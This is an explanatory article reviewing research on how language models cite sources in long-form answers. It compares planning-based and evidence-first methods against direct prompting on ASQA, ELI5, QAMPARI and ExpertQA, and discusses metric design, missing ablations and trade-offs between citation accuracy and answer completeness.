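F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of sentences whose cited passages fully support them, and a sentence without a citation counts as a failure. Precision is the share of citations that are relevant to their sentence.

Suppose an answer about the lighthouse gives the year of construction, citing passage 1, and the year the last keeper left, citing passage 2. It then adds an invented height without a citation. On ALCE, precision is 100% because both citations are right, but recall is only 67%, so F1 is 80%. A model therefore can't improve its ALCE score by leaving doubtful sentences uncited. AutoAIS would be 100%, because it ignores uncited sentences.

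ALCE also reduces the problem of the shared classifier, because it uses a different classifier from the one that produced the silver citations, though both are versions of the 11-billion-parameter T5.

### Against the ChatGPT of 2023

The main comparison is with the ChatGPT model of March 2023, so the results don't show how well current models cite. ChatGPT received instructions, a few worked examples and five passages per question, while LongT5 with planning received ten passages and no examples.

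| Dataset | Citation F1, ChatGPT | Citation F1, planned LongT5 | Correctness, planned LongT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 73.0 | 77.8 | 33.8 |
| ELI5 | 50.5 | 60.9 | 5.2 |
| QAMPARI | 20.7 | 10.8 | 12.9 |
| Average | 48.1 | 49.8 | 17.3 |

The three-billion-parameter model cited more accurately than ChatGPT on ASQA and ELI5, but scored only about half as much on QAMPARI. Fierro and colleagues conclude that attribution is "a transferable skill" across datasets and tasks, though the QAMPARI result supports this less than the other two do. The format may be part of the problem, since the model had learned to write a paragraph and QAMPARI answers are lists.

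ChatGPT's answers were also more complete, with an average correctness of 24.4 against 17.3. Fierro and colleagues point out that their model had seen no examples from these datasets, while ChatGPT had seen a few.

People then judged the citations in answers to 50 questions from ASQA and 50 from ELI5. They found that the cited passages fully supported 88.11% of the planned model's cited sentences and 76.51% of ChatGPT's. The lead was similar on both datasets and statistically significant. They did not judge answers from QAMPARI, where the planned model had done badly.

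The 88% is surprisingly high. On AQuAMuSe, raters with the same instructions found full support for only 49.41% of this model's sentences, and models usually do worse on unfamiliar data. The raters also agreed with one another much more often on ALCE (93% of the time on ASQA and 89% on ELI5) than on AQuAMuSe (70%). Perhaps the ALCE sentences were easier to judge, but Fierro and colleagues don't discuss the difference. The human scores are therefore more useful for comparing systems within one study than for estimating how often the model cites correctly in general.

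### Well cited and incomplete

On ELI5, raters found full support for 87.42% of the planned model's cited sentences, but its answers contained only about one in twenty of the claims in the reference answers (a correctness score of 5.2). Answers from Vicuna-13B, an open model from 2023, contained about twice as many (10.0), but its citations were far worse, with an F1 of 17.4.

If someone asks why the lighthouse closed, a model could answer "The last keeper left in 1985" and correctly cite passage 2. That answer would get a perfect citation F1 without explaining why the lighthouse closed.

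ELI5's reference answers come from Reddit users, and a good explanation can make different points from theirs, so the low score doesn't mean that 95% of what the model wrote was wrong. But Vicuna was scored against the same references, so they can't fully explain why the planned model did worse.

### What the comparison leaves out

In their abstract, Fierro and colleagues write that their models cite more accurately than pipelines "lacking a planning component". But on ALCE, LongT5 with planning also differs from ChatGPT in being another kind of model, reading twice as many passages, and having been trained on thousands of answers with citations. Any of these differences could have improved its citations.

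Testing a LongT5 trained on the same cited answers, but without plans, would have isolated the effect of planning. Fierro and colleagues had trained such a model for AQuAMuSe but report no ALCE results for it. On AQuAMuSe, its AutoAIS score was within 1.5 points of the abstractive model's, so it might have beaten ChatGPT on ASQA and ELI5 too. They suspect that their model cites well because it was trained on answers with citations.

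Other researchers would have to rebuild the models to run this test. Fierro and colleagues promise data and code in a footnote to the preprint, but the footnote has a placeholder where the web address should be. The conference's online record for the paper has no link to either.

### Asking newer models to plan

Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prompted Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, both from 2024, to plan with questions, without training them to do so. They did this in *Citekit*, an open-source toolkit for running different citation methods on the same questions. Its version of the blueprint method cites the 2024 paper by Narayan and colleagues.

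Their first prompt asks the model for up to four sub-questions that the passages can answer. The second asks it to answer all of them, with citations. Shen and colleagues compared the results on ASQA with those of the same models prompted to answer directly:

| Model | Method | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Direct | 40.5 | 47.2 | 53.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | Question plan | 40.8 | 68.5 | 71.3 |
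| GPT-4o | Direct | 41.0 | 59.5 | 61.3 |
| GPT-4o | Question plan | 41.2 | 68.5 | 83.0 |

This is closer to the comparison missing from the ALCE experiment, because each model serves as its own baseline. F1, which combines recall and precision, rises by about 20 points for Llama 3 and 15 for GPT-4o, with almost no change in correctness. These gains are much larger than the 1.5 points that the abstractive plan added on AQuAMuSe, possibly because LongT5 without a plan had already learned to cite from thousands of examples, which left less for a plan to improve.

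These numbers warrant caution because the prompt for writing sub-questions included two examples from ASQA itself, so the models had seen how the dataset divides its questions. ASQA's correctness score also rewards covering the dataset's sub-questions, although correctness barely rose.

The table of results may also contain errors. With question plans, the two models have the same citation recall (68.5) and the same average answer length (75.8 words), an unlikely coincidence. GPT-4o's scores for direct prompting are also within 0.1 of its scores for a method that works from summaries on five measures. If someone copied numbers into the wrong rows, readers can't tell from the table which are right.

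A plan can also lead a model off the subject. In one example, the question is when Toronto hosted baseball's All-Star Game. The answer based on a question plan correctly gives 1991, then adds two cited sentences that don't help the person who asked, one about the 1982 game in Montreal and one about the 2008 game in New York.

Several methods that check or edit the text scored higher on citations than planning alone. One verifies each statement and retrieves more documents when it finds no support. With Llama 3 it reached a citation recall of 73.4 and a precision of 73.1, and its correctness was also slightly higher. A prompted version of Self-RAG, which writes one sentence at a time and checks it against newly retrieved documents, reached a recall of 82.7 and a precision of 80.2, but its correctness was lower, at 35.7. However, when the model was prompted to criticise and revise its own answer,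 its citations were worse than with direct prompting.

Planning can also be combined with editing. Shen and colleagues' own method splits the question into smaller ones, answers them separately, then merges the answers and removes unnecessary citations. With Llama 3, it scored 78.4 on recall and 79.3 on precision, well above the question plan alone, but lost 2.5 points of correctness.

### Choosing the evidence before writing

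A question plan determines what a sentence should be about, but the model still has to find the right passage and cite it. Three other methods choose the evidence first and write from it. They resemble Fierro and colleagues' approach, but there is no sign that they derive from it, and none of the papers on them cites Fierro and colleagues' 2024 paper. The earliest of the three papers, which appeared at the same conference, cites Narayan and colleagues' 2021 and 2023 work on planning, and the other two cite the earliest.

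In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) have a model copy the relevant spans from the documents, some shorter than a sentence. The model groups the spans, one group per planned sentence, and then writes each sentence from its group. The spans become the citations, so a reader can check a few dozen words instead of a whole document.

Narayan and colleagues also tested the method with Google's Gemini, comparing it with direct prompting, which cited entire documents. On long-form questions, human raters judged 94.4% of the new method's sentences fully supported, compared with 87.6% for direct prompting, and the time needed to check an answer fell from 59 to 35 seconds. The automatic score rose far more, from 49.8 to 89.3. The human ratings are probably the better guide, because entailment classifiers are less reliable on long inputs and the directly prompted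 model cited over 2,000 tokens per sentence.

On summaries of several news articles, support fell from 89.3% to 79.9%, though checking still took about half as long. Many of the unsupported sentences were partly supported, and the missing details often appeared next to the selected piece. The model could still see the surrounding text while writing and sometimes took information from it.

Wan, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *GENERATION PROGRAMS*, prevent this by showing the writing model only the chosen sentences. A model first writes a short executable program, with one line for each sentence of the answer. For example, one line might be an instruction to merge source sentences 15 and 16 with an emphasis on empathy and critical thinking. A model then carries out that instruction under a separate prompt, and the new sentence automatically cites sentences 15 and 16.

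Every sentence then has a citation, but the citation can still be wrong if the rewriting adds or changes something. On ASQA, the source sentences entailed the output of only 85.8% of these steps. Wan and colleagues found and redid the failed steps without rewriting the whole answer, which raised citation F1 from 79.4 to 83.4 when the model cited individual sentences.

In *CAGE* (July 2026), Yan, Li and colleagues train one model to list the points an answer can make and link each to the documents that support it. A second model turns each point into a sentence and copies its citations from these links. If the first model finds nothing that the documents support, the system declines to answer.

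Yan and colleagues tested their maps with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are far newer than the models in the other experiments. Their maps contain statements rather than questions, so the results don't show how well question plans work with recent models. The table compares direct prompting with each of the last two methods (citing whole documents). The ExpertQA dataset has questions written by experts in various fields.

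| Method | Writing model | Dataset | Citation F1 | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | GPT-4o | ASQA | 62.7 → 87.1 | 44.0 → 41.0 |
| Program | Llama 3.3 70B | ASQA | 72.0 → 80.6 | 51.8 → 46.1 |
| Map | GPT-5.5 | ASQA | 70.7 → 92.3 | 66.2 → 61.4 |
| Map | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ASQA | 73.2 → 94.5 | 70.5 → 65.3 |
| Map | GPT-5.5 | ExpertQA | 49.8 → 89.2 | 46.7 → 32.9 |
| Map | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ExpertQA | 53.8 → 90.9 | 47.7 → 36.7 |

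The two papers measure correctness differently, so only the changes within a row are comparable. In every row, citations became more accurate and correctness fell.

These gains contrast with Fierro and colleagues' attempts to tie citations to the plan, which lowered AutoAIS by 10 to 14 points. The difference may come from the text given to the writing model. LongT5 received all ten passages, so it could take a fact from one passage after the plan had pointed to another. The writing model in a program receives only the sentences it will cite, and the map leaves out documents that support none of its points.

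Part of the loss in correctness may come from the scoring. Wan and colleagues' largest loss was on a set of 45 long-form questions, where correctness meant similarity in wording to a reference answer. When two people compared 25 answers with the references for content, they rated the programs' answers higher, 4.3 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. That sample is small, and the printed examples include a real omission. On whether public schools should teach religion, the program's answer covers only the educational benefits. The directly prompted answer also mentions that the US Supreme Court has ruled against religious activities in public schools, though it attaches 20 citations to one sentence.

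Yan and colleagues report no such human check, and the losses on ExpertQA are large. One likely cause is that a model answering directly can add facts from memory. On ASQA, about 40% of the facts in GPT-5.5's and Claude's direct answers had no support in the five retrieved documents. With the map, the share fell to 7.2% for GPT-5.5 and 5.8% for Claude, though some of the facts left out were probably true.

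Another cause is errors in the map. Yan and colleagues found that the first model loses supporting evidence in 15.42% of cases on average, and the second model is unlikely to recover it. Fierro and colleagues' abstractive model doesn't have this problem, because it can still use all ten passages even if the plan omits a question.
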